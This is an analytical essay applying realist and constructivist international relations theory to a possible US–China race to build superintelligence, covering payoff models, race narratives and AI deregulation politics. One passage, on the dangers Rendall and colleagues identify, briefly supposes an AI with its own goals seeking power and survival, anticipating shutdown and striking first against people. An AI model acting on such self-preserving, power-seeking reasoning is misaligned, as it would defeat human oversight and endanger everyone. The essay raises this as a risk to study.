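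Katzke and Futerman's answer about an unaware China is weaker. A government might race because its rival is unaware of the stakes now but could recognize them later, an opportunity that offensive realists expect great powers to take. A motive for war also doesn't make war likely, since attacking a nuclear power could be as dangerous as what the attack was meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might gamble on keeping the war limited. They add that spying could make an attack unnecessary, but then American spending would also be advancing China's project.

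An AI able to overwhelm the world's armies would be the worst AI to lose control of. A decisive advantage also requires a sudden leap in ability, which gives engineers the least time to develop methods of control. This argument is persuasive, but it shows only that the assumption of a decisive advantage raises the risk of losing control. It doesn't show how high that risk is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that.

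They also argue that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could dominate their own country as easily as foreign ones, so an American victory might end American democracy. This concern matters a great deal to Americans, but it does not follow from the assumptions of defensive realism. Waltz assumed only that states want to survive, and a United States that became a dictatorship would still have survived as a state.

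Finally, Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits the argument only if each cell gives the column player's payoff first.) By the same calculation as for the hunters, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent sure that its rival will, so even poor verification might be enough.

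The same paper also describes a United States that expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. This example requires much more trust than the payoff table because in the table a race is nearly as bad as being left behind, while here it is only a tenth as bad. The trust needed therefore depends on how dangerous a race is, which is the point in dispute.

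### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

The three dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in a race partly overlap with these. The simplest is that a state may start a race and be overtaken. At most one side can win, and the United States has no guarantee of winning, even if it provoked China into racing.

The next danger is war, which could start even if no state planned to stop a rival's project. A race would push states to automate weapons faster and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Hidden cyberattacks could disable a government's forces without its knowledge, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. Taiwan increases these risks because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China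 claims the island.

Both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new. A race takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy. Rendall and colleagues note that realist reasoning may apply to the AI as well. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and a better chance of survival, so an AI with goals of its own might seek both. If people feared that the AI would gain power over them, and the AI expected them to shut it down, each might have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Anarchy could then end with the AI, rather than any state, at the top.

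Each state in a race to superintelligence has an interest in its rivals' safety, because a rival's failure could kill everyone, whereas in an ordinary arms race it would be good news. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues similarly recommend sharing methods for controlling AI. This would not require much trust, but a government would have to be sure that it was not also helping its rival build more capable AI.

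### When is a pause in a state's own interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to determine how bad loss of control would have to be before a selfish state chose to pause. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. A safe victory is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe.

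Let *s* be the safety of racing (0.85), and let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. The number *σ* measures how much luck matters, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* measures the boost from racing. If the rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when

*C* ≥ *WL*(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(1 − *s*) − 1

If the rival races, the condition is

*C* ≥ *sWL*(eᴮ − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1

If two equal states (*L* = 0.5) compete in a winner-take-all contest (*W* = 1) and *σ* = 0.1, then *B* is 1.5 and the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. The table gives one state's average payoff for three values of *C*.

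| *C* | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.43 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | Do the same as the rival |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When *C* is 0, a catastrophe is as bad as a rival's victory. A government that cares only about its own survival might see the two as equally bad, since it would not survive either. It would race, although both states would do better if both paused. When *C* is 2, the states are in a stag hunt, and each must be about 79 per cent sure that the other will pause before it pauses too. When *C* is 5, each needs to be only 20 per cent sure.

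The thresholds also depend on other beliefs about the technology. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall to 0.81 and 5.91. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, a state whose rival pauses will pause as well only if *C* is at least 2.93.

A race is harder to settle when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an advantage of 0.2, enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader does best to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard still does best to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It suggests that a moratorium could fail because of the weaker state, even if the stronger one sincerely wanted it.

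The model is less about a moratorium than its title implies, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and takes the prize. A real ban would leave both without superintelligence, and the model includes no payoff for that outcome. Roussel and colleagues also describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their formulas.

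They argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is fairly weak evidence about what leaders would do in a race. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration worries about whether superintelligence would share human goals.

In every row of the table, both states live under anarchy and pursue only their own interests. Because there is no authority above them, no one else can make the decision for them, but anarchy alone doesn't determine whether it is rational for a government to race, copy its rival or pause alone. That depends on what the government believes about a technology that nobody has built.

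## The constructivist reply: anarchy depends on beliefs

Governments also have beliefs about each other. An American official who heard that a British laboratory was close to superintelligence might be curious or even pleased. The same news about a Chinese laboratory would cause alarm, although no higher authority governs either country. Constructivists attribute the difference to states' ideas about one another, and argue that anarchy alone does not make states enemies.

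The best-known statement of this view is Wendt's *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992). Wendt accepted that the states of his day lived in a competitive world of self-help, but he denied that anarchy explained it.

### What Waltz's definition leaves out

We can't tell from anarchy and the distribution of power whether two states will be friends or enemies. Canada and Cuba are both close to the United States and much weaker than it, but American military power means something very different to each. Wendt wrote in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones.

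The realist Stephen Walt had already argued that states respond to threats and not only to power. Wendt treated this as a concession, because what counts as a threat depends partly on what states believe about each other. He concluded that Waltz's definition of structure also had to include the identities and interests that states acquire by dealing with one another. He called self-help an "institution", meaning a fairly stable set of such identities and interests. Such institutions may be hostile or friendly.

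Sovereignty is another institution. Australia could occupy Vanuatu, and Wendt thought that even the cost of sanctions would probably be negligible. He argued that Australia doesn't do so because it recognises Vanuatu's right to exist. A realist might answer that Australia has no interest in occupying Vanuatu, but Wendt thought this recognition explained the lack of interest. European states did not recognise such a right for the African and Native American peoples they conquered.

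### The first encounter

To show where self-help could come from if not from anarchy, Wendt imagined two actors, "ego" and "alter", meeting for the first time. Each is armed and wants to survive, and neither wants conquest. Ego makes some gesture, such as laying down its weapons or advancing. Alter has to guess what ego meant, and responds. Ego then interprets the response, and so on. After enough rounds, each has settled expectations about the other and a matching idea of its own role. If the early gestures were frightening, the two will have learned to treat each other as threats, and their own interaction will have created a self-help world.

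He then asked how we would react to aliens. If they arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would fight. If they came in one ship with what seemed to be a message of peace, we would be alert but would probably try to reassure them. Realists tend to advise assuming the worst, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replied that a mistake could also be fatal inside a country, where any stranger might be a murderer, and that society would be impossible if people always acted on the worst case. People instead judge by probabilities, which they learn from what others do.

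This is a good answer to anyone who thinks states must always assume the worst, but the size of a possible loss matters as well as its probability. A hunter in the stag hunt who stood to lose 10 had to be more than 92 per cent sure of his partner before he stayed at his post. Aliens who could cross space might also be able to destroy us, so even a small chance of hostility could justify serious precautions, and the aliens would then have to guess what those precautions meant.

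Some states are aggressive, and a single predator can force its neighbours to arm. Wendt accepted this, but he thought the result depended on when the predator appeared. States that already distrust each other will struggle to unite against it and may fall out again once it has gone, whereas states that regard an attack on one as an attack on all can defeat it and stay at peace among themselves. In 1992 he thought the end of the Soviet threat need not revive old fears among NATO's members if they had other reasons to care about one another's security. NATO still exists 35 years after the Soviet Union collapsed, which fits his view, though Russia has given the allies a new reason to stay together.

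### Enemies, rivals and friends

In his 1999 book, Wendt described three "cultures" of anarchy, each built around one role.

| Culture | Role | What a state expects of others | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian | Enemy | They deny its right to exist | Limited only by weakness or outside constraint |
| Lockean | Rival | They accept its right to exist but may try to take territory or change its behaviour | Limited by mutual recognition |
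| Kantian | Friend | They will help it against outside threats | Not used to settle disputes |

A government that faces an enemy tends to plan for the worst case and judge the other side by its weapons. It distrusts conciliatory gestures and may consider striking first. The other government sees this behaviour and concludes it faces an enemy too. Wendt called power politics of this kind a self-fulfilling prophecy, because "its beliefs generate actions that confirm those beliefs". He thought some enemies were real and others imagined. The Nazis really were a mortal threat to the Jews, while the threat they saw in the Jews was a fantasy. But once two states act as enemies, each becomes dangerous to the other, whatever they wanted at first.

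Enmity can also spread through a whole system. When enough states treat each other as enemies, governments begin to expect hostility from every other state, including newcomers that have done nothing hostile.

The United States and China mostly behave as rivals. They recognise each other and trade on a large scale, and Washington lets Nvidia sell China some powerful AI chips. The prospect of superintelligence could push them toward enmity, because today's limits on violence would do little to reassure a government that expected its rival to gain the power to disarm it within a few years.

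### Can states know what others will want?

Dale Copeland's 2000 review of Wendt's book, which opens the collection *Constructivism and International Relations*, grants that realism would suffer a crushing blow if Wendt were right. Copeland mainly objects that Wendt neglects uncertainty. States worry about relative power because they cannot be sure what others want now and are even less sure what others will want later. A government that seems friendly may be hiding its aims, or it may lose the next election.

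Mearsheimer builds his theory on the premise that states can never be completely certain of each other's intentions. Wendt accepts this premise but disputes what follows from it. Mearsheimer argues that uncertainty gives great powers a reason to fear one another and to seek more power. Wendt can reply that states fear some states more than others, even though they can't be certain about any of them. American officials can't be sure what a British government will want in 2050, yet they don't prepare for war with Britain.

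Wendt's reply works better for ordinary weapons than for superintelligence. If a British government with only ordinary weapons became hostile in 2050, the United States would have time to respond. But if superintelligence gave its owner a permanent advantage, everyone else would depend on the goodwill of every government that later controlled it. Even an American who trusts Britain completely might not want Britain to have the power to permanently disarm the United States.

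Fiammenghi (2018) borrows Wendt's title, *Anarchy is what states make of it*, for an article arguing that the claim is either trivial or wrong. It is trivial if it means that relations among states are social and that their identities can change, since Waltz knew both, and wrong if it means that the states in a system all share the same norms. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other, but this did not give them a common culture.

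Fiammenghi also rejects the charge that Waltz secretly assumed all states are selfish. In Waltz's theory, states can have any character. Two states that detest each other's ideologies may still ally against a third because their situation pushes them to, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Hitler. On this reading, competition continues unless all or nearly all states become permanently peaceful.

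Fiammenghi is right that two states can fear each other without sharing any norms. But a self-fulfilling prophecy requires only that each side's expectations lead it to act in ways that alarm the other. An AI agreement also wouldn't need permanent peace among nearly all states. The United States and China could slow AI development if they trusted each other on this one subject for as long as the agreement lasted.

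### Where the story of a race came from

Wendt's argument suggests asking whether a race to superintelligence exists or whether people only believe that it does. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that the race narrative is powerful but misleading. They write that most influential policy advisers in China doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent, and that the leadership had not made it a national target. In their account, American companies were racing one another and used the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

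Ó hÉigeartaigh's "The Most Dangerous Fiction", also from 2025, addresses the idea that the winner of an AI race would gain lasting dominance. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind the strong version of this idea, including that AI can speed up AI research and that a leader could eventually keep or widen its advantage indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh considered it plausible that AI would reach the point where a leader could do this. The "fiction" is therefore the story of a race for that advantage, which he thought dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

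Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of his co-authors, draws on newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, companies' policy papers and interviews with China specialists. Nearly all the people it quotes promoting a race are American. It says American fears of losing the race began in 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". When a congressional commission recommended an American Manhattan Project in 2024, Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for the recommendation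 "threadbare".

This kind of research is good at showing who spread a story, and some of these people stood to gain contracts or lighter regulation. It can't show that the story is false, because people with something to gain may still be telling the truth. China's 2017 plan also shows that Americans did not invent the competition from nothing. In Wendt's terms, China made a gesture and Americans had to interpret it.

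### What China is trying to build

Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The government's main plan for the technology, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without giving one country permanent control of it. The government also has not tried to gather the country's computing power into a single programme, which a state-led rush to AGI would probably require.

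The strongest counterevidence comes from Chinese developers. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the firms explicitly aiming for superintelligence. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as determined competitors who would probably get there soon after if American labs reached superintelligence.

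The Chinese government has also begun to mention the goal. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, it undertakes to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer finds the wording cautious and thinks it commits China to no particular approach. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less ambitious. Still, governments often explore a technology before they decide to race to develop it.

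Spending is harder to interpret. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its investors and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This could mean that Chinese developers are less ambitious, or that they have less capital and, because of American export controls, fewer advanced chips to buy. Several prominent Chinese scientists also believe that AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. Measuring Chinese ambition only by the size of data centres would miss their work.

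China is therefore competing hard in AI, and some of its companies want AGI, but there is little sign that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues reached much the same judgement in October 2026. The title of the Wire China article is too broad if "China" includes Alibaba, but the article's claim about the leadership is fairly well supported.

The word "race" is also misleading. A critique on Lawfare points out that a race has a finish line, while military AI involves a build-up of dangerous capabilities with no fixed end. Two countries can compete for decades over a general-purpose technology without either believing that second place means defeat. They are more likely to take large risks if they believe there is a finish line, whether or not there is one.

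### How a false belief comes true

Suppose that China is not racing to superintelligence but American officials believe it is. The belief could make itself true in five steps:

1. American officials conclude that they must get there first.
2. They restrict China's access to chips, subsidise their own developers and relax safety rules.
3. Chinese officials see these measures and infer that the United States wants to dominate them.
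4. People in China who favour caution lose influence, and the government starts a crash programme.
5. American officials discover the programme and take it as proof that they were right.

The second step has partly happened. In October 2022 the Biden administration placed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China, motivated in part by concern about AGI. There is some evidence for the next two steps. In July 2025 the Trump administration declared a race for "global dominance" in the first line of its AI plan. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Transformer reports this single remark at second hand, from an American who was in Shanghai for the conference, but it describes the mechanism exactly. The crash programme has not appeared.

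A false belief about superintelligence may also last longer than most, because so little can disprove it. A claim that a rival has a thousand missiles is easier to test than a claim that it is on its way to an invention nobody can define. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI attract money even though they concern a future too vague for anyone to check today.

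It may not take much to start the process. Suppose neither state is racing, but each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is. Like the hunters in the first payoff table, each holds back only while it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too, so it will race once it puts the chance that its rival is racing above one-third. Now and then, each can take a precaution that could also be part of a race, such as restricting exports or building a huge data centre. A racing state would do so 90 per cent of the time, and a cautious one 60 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each precaution a state observes multiplies its estimate of the odds that its rival is racing by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

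| Initial fear | After one precaution | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 27% | 36%, so it races |
| 20% | 27% | 36%, so it races | | |
| 30% | 39%, so it races | | | |

Nobody in this example wants a race or reasons badly. The table also shows that an exaggerated story can do harm without convincing anyone that a race is certain. If it raises a government's initial fear from 10 to 30 per cent, one ambiguous precaution instead of four is enough to set off a race.

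Restraint can reverse the process. If a racing state would pass up a precaution 10 per cent of the time and a cautious state 40 per cent, one visible act of restraint would divide the odds that a state is racing by four. A rival that put the probability of racing at 36 per cent would lower it to about 12. These figures illustrate Wendt's reassuring gesture. But if a racing state would fake restraint as often as a cautious one practised it, observers would learn nothing from the gesture. Copeland's objection is strongest here, because much of AI development is hard for outsiders to see.

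### Telling belief from structure

An arms race looks much the same from outside whether it began with a mistaken or a sound judgement about the rival. One way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether fear rose before or after the thing feared appeared. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, cited R1 as evidence that the revocation had been right, but the model's release can hardly have been the reason for it.

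Biden's officials tried to keep advanced chips from China, partly because they feared that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and preferred to sell American chips widely so that the world would run on American technology. The balance of power between the United States and China had not changed enough to explain this reversal, so beliefs about AI probably played a part. Yet both administrations thought that they were in a race with China, as a structural theory would lead us to expect.

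A comparison with friendly states would be more informative, but no suitable case has arisen. If a British company were about to build superintelligence and Washington reacted as it would to a Chinese company doing so, anarchy would explain the reaction better than enmity would.

The most revealing evidence would come from correcting American officials' belief that China has a crash programme. Suppose inspectors gave them good reason to think it had none. If the officials then slowed American development, the race had depended on a mistake. If they pressed on because China could start a programme next year, the cause would be closer to the one Copeland and Mearsheimer describe. The test would have to separate government policy from commercial competition, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete with one another even if China gave up AI.

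The same reasoning applies to China. If its leaders began to race soon after American restrictions and gave those restrictions as their reason, this would support the constructivist account. If they began only when the technology started to look decisive, with no new American provocation, structure would be the better explanation. The two accounts would be hard to tell apart if new restrictions came in the same few months that the technology started to look decisive, which could happen.

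### Why "constructed" does not mean "easily changed"

A realist could accept Wendt's argument about origins and still reply that states, having learned to fear each other, cannot unlearn that fear. Wendt anticipated this reply and partly agreed. He gave two reasons why a system that people made can still resist change. First, each state has to take the system as given. A state that behaves generously in a hostile system will probably suffer for it, even if every other state privately regrets the hostility. Second, governments become attached to their roles. They have made promises to voters and allies, and giving up an old enemy can be damaging and confusing.

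The side of the road people drive on, for example, is pure convention, yet a driver who switches sides alone will soon have an accident. Sweden was able to switch from left to right in 1967, after about four years of preparation, because its government could order everyone to switch on the same morning. States under anarchy have no one above them who can give such an order.

In 1999 Wendt added that states may follow the norms of a culture for three different reasons: because others force them to, because it serves their interests, or because they think it right. The culture becomes harder to change as states move from the first reason to the last. Wendt drew the odd conclusion that realists, who think shared ideas matter little, should expect them to be easy to change, while constructivists should expect deeply held ideas to be hard to change.

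The same distinction is useful for AI. A developer that hurries only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that slows everybody. One that makes money from the race will need a further incentive to accept such a rule. An official who sincerely believes that history has chosen America to lead the world into the age of AI may want to keep racing even after the Chinese threat has disappeared.

Wendt was more hopeful about states that had become aggressive because others had attacked them, since reassurance and better treatment might change them again. If a state's aggression came entirely from within, other states could only defend themselves until it changed or fell. Policymakers seldom know which kind of state they are dealing with, and mistaking one for the other could be disastrous.

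With AI, it also matters how early anyone tries to correct mistaken beliefs. At present, an American who wrongly thinks China is racing to superintelligence might change his mind after reading Chinese plans and budgets. If fear of the United States eventually led China to start a crash programme, better information would only confirm that he should be worried. The two governments would then have to stop a real race, with new laboratories, careers and military plans depending on it.

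## Neoclassical realism: domestic politics as a filter

Constructivists doubt that anarchy makes states compete unless they already see one another as enemies or rivals. Neoclassical realists think the pressure to compete is real, but that it affects policy only through leaders, who may misread it, and governments, which may be unable to act on it.

Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, gave the school its name in a review of five books. On this view, a country's foreign policy depends first on its material power relative to other countries. It seeks more influence abroad as its power grows and less as its power shrinks. This holds only over the long term, because there is no perfect "transmission belt" between power and policy. Leaders act on their own estimates of power, which may be wrong, and they can't always use their country's money and manpower. Neoclassical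 realists try to explain how countries respond to changes in their power, which Waltz's theory left out.

In 1890 the United States was the world's largest industrial economy, but its army had fewer than 30,000 men. Fareed Zakaria, who wrote one of the five books, argued that the federal government was too weak to turn much of the country's wealth into military strength, and that this delayed its rise as a great power.

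Thomas Christensen, whose work Rose also reviewed, found that the Truman administration did not grasp how far Britain had declined until 1947. The shock led it to start actively containing the Soviet Union, and it then had to persuade Americans to pay. According to Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman's *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy*, Christensen argues that both Truman and Mao Zedong competed too hard in less important regions to win support at home for policies that mattered more, and that the hostility between their countries was an unintended result. An American official who wants Congress to pay for chip factories and power stations has a similar reason to describe AI as a race with China.

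### Which way do the causes run?

Several theories connect domestic politics with the international system, but they arrange the causes differently.

| Approach | Chain of causes |
|---|---|
| Waltz's second image | Domestic politics → war or peace |
| Second image reversed | International pressure → domestic politics |
| Offensive realism | International pressure → foreign policy |
| Defensive realism | International pressure → sensible policy; domestic politics → reckless policy |
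| Neoclassical realism | International pressure → domestic politics → foreign policy |

According to the second image, bad states cause wars, so reforming them should bring peace. A neoclassical realist expects a reformed state to face the same pressure, though it may handle that pressure differently. Waltz objected to purely domestic theories, and Rose adds the objection that countries with similar governments often behave differently abroad.

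In his 1978 article "The Second Image Reversed", the political scientist Peter Gourevitch inverted Waltz's second image by arguing that war and the world economy help shape a country's institutions and decide which groups have power. Europe's wars, for example, gave kings a reason to build tax offices and standing armies. Gourevitch wanted to explain domestic politics, whereas neoclassical realists usually take it as given and ask how it affects foreign policy.

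Both processes may be at work in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that American companies currently seem to have more drive and ability to build powerful AI than their government. It also mentions military AI awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If rivalry with China makes these companies richer and better connected in Washington, and they then lobby on China policy, international pressure has helped create the domestic influence that filters it. A scholar who counted all that influence as a domestic cause would underestimate the effect of structure.

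### The four filters

Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell tried to put the school in order in *Neoclassical Realist Theory of International Politics* (2016). They grouped the domestic influences under four headings:

- **leaders' images**, or what a president and a few senior officials believe about the world (this is not Waltz's use of "image");
- **strategic culture**, the assumptions a country's elite and public share about when and how to use its power;
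- **relations between state and society**, including how far business and voters support the government and how much it can get from them;
- **domestic institutions**, the rules that settle who decides and who can block a decision.

Domestic politics can affect whether leaders notice a threat, how they decide to respond, and whether anybody carries out the decision. Marion Messmer, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, writes that earlier neoclassical realists had mostly explained odd cases or the foreign policy of particular states. Ripsman and his co-authors wanted a theory of international politics as a whole.

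The filters should matter most when a threat is distant or hard to read. Governments facing an immediate and obvious danger would probably act to escape it whatever their domestic politics, but when the signs are unclear, leaders' temperaments and the advice they receive may decide what they do. The threat from superintelligence is still unclear, so neoclassical realists would expect domestic politics to strongly influence how governments respond to it.

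### A threat that France did not answer

In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller studies what he calls underbalancing. A state underbalances when it fails to recognise a dangerous threat, chooses not to react, or reacts feebly, although its efforts are needed to stop an aggressor. He traces this to disagreement among leaders about the threat, divisions within the leadership, a divided society, and a government too weak to take risks. He tests the theory on cases including interwar Britain and France.

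In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that the Treaty of Versailles had closed to the German army. France had a larger army and an obvious interest in keeping German troops out, but it reinforced its own border, appealed to the League of Nations and let them stay.

All four of Schweller's conditions were present. Albert Sarraut's government was France's ninth since Hitler became chancellor three years earlier, and it would hold office only until an election seven weeks away. Much of the right feared communism more than Germany. A week before German troops marched into the Rhineland, the lower house of parliament had approved a treaty with the Soviet Union over the right's objections. Riots in Paris in 1934 had killed more than a dozen people. The generals, who greatly overestimated the German force, told ministers that expelling it would require a general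 mobilisation, and few politicians wanted to call up voters so close to the election.

This account of a weak government is persuasive, but the structure of the international system could also explain France's inaction. When there are several great powers, each can hope that another will take on the burden of resisting an aggressor. French ministers were unwilling to act without Britain, and Britain did not want to act. A united France might have hesitated for the same reason.

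Events later that year also fit the theory poorly. The election brought in a left-wing coalition under Léon Blum, whom many conservatives hated, and French society was at least as divided as it had been in March. Yet in September Blum's government began a rearmament programme worth 14 billion francs. A defender of Schweller could reasonably answer that the German threat had become clearer by then. But in that case the pressure and the filters were changing together, and it is hard to separate their effects using a few cases from one decade.

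Underbalancing may also be uncommon. In a 2018 exchange of letters by Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues, Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent report that between 1816 and 1990 the great powers reacted promptly to one another's military build-ups and innovations about 80 per cent of the time. They found only six clear cases in which great powers balanced by forming alliances, five of them in wartime. Domestic filters would then be needed mainly to explain the remaining fifth. Those cases could still matter, since one failure to resist an aggressor can do more harm than many prompt responses can prevent.

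### Does the school explain too much?

In "Is Anybody Still a Realist?" (1999), Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik complained that self-described realists had borrowed so many causes from other theories, including domestic politics and ideas, that the name no longer meant much. Critics call such a school "degenerative", meaning that its followers keep patching the theory after it fails and seldom use it to predict anything new.

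Neoclassical realists have since patched the theory with more filters. *Rethinking neoclassical realism at theory's end* (Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues, 2020) lists filters including the type of government, its ability to raise resources, public opinion, the media, culture, identity and leaders' beliefs. Kevin Narizny argued in 2017 that neoclassical realists' aims of putting the international system first and bringing in domestic politics wherever it helps are incompatible.

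Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman replied to Narizny in the 2018 exchange. They argued that states have many goals but put security first because they could not pursue the others without it. They allowed that, in extreme circumstances, leaders about to lose power may put their own position ahead of national security if they expect the damage to be small. Narizny thought this exception made the theory impossible to refute. He pointed out that a British government can fall at almost any time, so it is unclear whether an "immediate" threat to its power means one two weeks away or two years away.

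The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, countries as different as Australia, France, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia joined the American "war on terror". Taliaferro and his co-authors saw this as proof that international pressure can override domestic differences. Narizny answered that domestic differences had mattered, because the United States needed only persuasion to win over Australia but gave Pakistan enormous amounts of aid.

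Whether the school still counts as realist is mostly a question about names, and some of its members say that good explanations matter more than theoretical purity. The charge that it can explain anything is more serious. Suppose a scholar looks for a domestic trait that separates two states that answered a threat from two that did not. A trait that occurs at random in half of all countries will fit the pattern one time in 16. With four such traits to choose from, the chance that at least one fits by luck is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or 23 per cent. With 20, it is 72 per cent.

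Choosing four filters in advance therefore helps a good deal, as long as nobody reinterprets them later to fit the event. Strategic culture is the easiest to reinterpret, because most countries have both warlike and peaceful traditions, and a historian can usually find one that matches what happened.

### Race talk in Washington

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the argument that a country must drop its safety rules to win the AI race and can fix the resulting problems after it wins. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice." He asks whether deregulation would make a country safer if the race were real, and leaves aside whether it is. The argument holds only if the lead will last, rules slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed is worth the extra danger.

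Abiri rejects all three. The measured performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, so a country might give up its safeguards for a lead that is gone within a year. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that terrorists and foreign propagandists would find powerful AI easier to misuse without safeguards.

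Abiri's evidence about short leads is good, although someone who expects a sudden leap to superintelligence could reply that a lead of a few months might be enough. His evidence that rules need not slow innovation is less direct because, as he acknowledges, much of it concerns environmental regulation. The cost of meeting a limit on car exhaust may be a poor guide to the cost of testing an AI model.

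If Abiri is right that deregulation would not help the United States win its rivalry with China, that rivalry is not enough to explain why American politicians want to deregulate. He attributes the push to domestic politics, where companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

The companies made the connection themselves. When the government asked for advice on its AI plan in early 2025, OpenAI warned that state laws could weaken the economy and national security, and it proposed a "voluntary partnership" between government and industry. Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic asked for fewer barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models for security dangers. As early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would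 strengthen Chinese companies.

According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, AI companies spent 2023 insisting that they favoured regulation, then changed their position as power in Washington shifted. The institute is a critic of the industry, but the timing suggests that rivalry with China alone does not explain the change, because China was a rival in both periods. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studied the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found that industry representatives were already appealing often to "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. In neoclassical realist terms, the companies drew on an existing strategic culture and adjusted their requests to whoever was in power.

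It is hard to tell whether lobbyists persuaded officials or the officials already agreed with them. When President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, he called its requirements "onerous". Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Both men may have reached these views without OpenAI's influence.

The companies did not always get their way, either. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, even though the president's party controlled both chambers and any senator could have used the same argument about China. The vote is a good example of a domestic institution stopping a policy that its supporters said international rivalry made necessary.

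### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?*) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

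A president who began by removing safety requirements had now negotiated new ones, although the rivalry with China continued. A theory that derived deregulation directly from that rivalry would struggle to explain the reversal. Neoclassical realists can explain it more easily, since a government can respond differently to the same pressure when its beliefs or supporters change.

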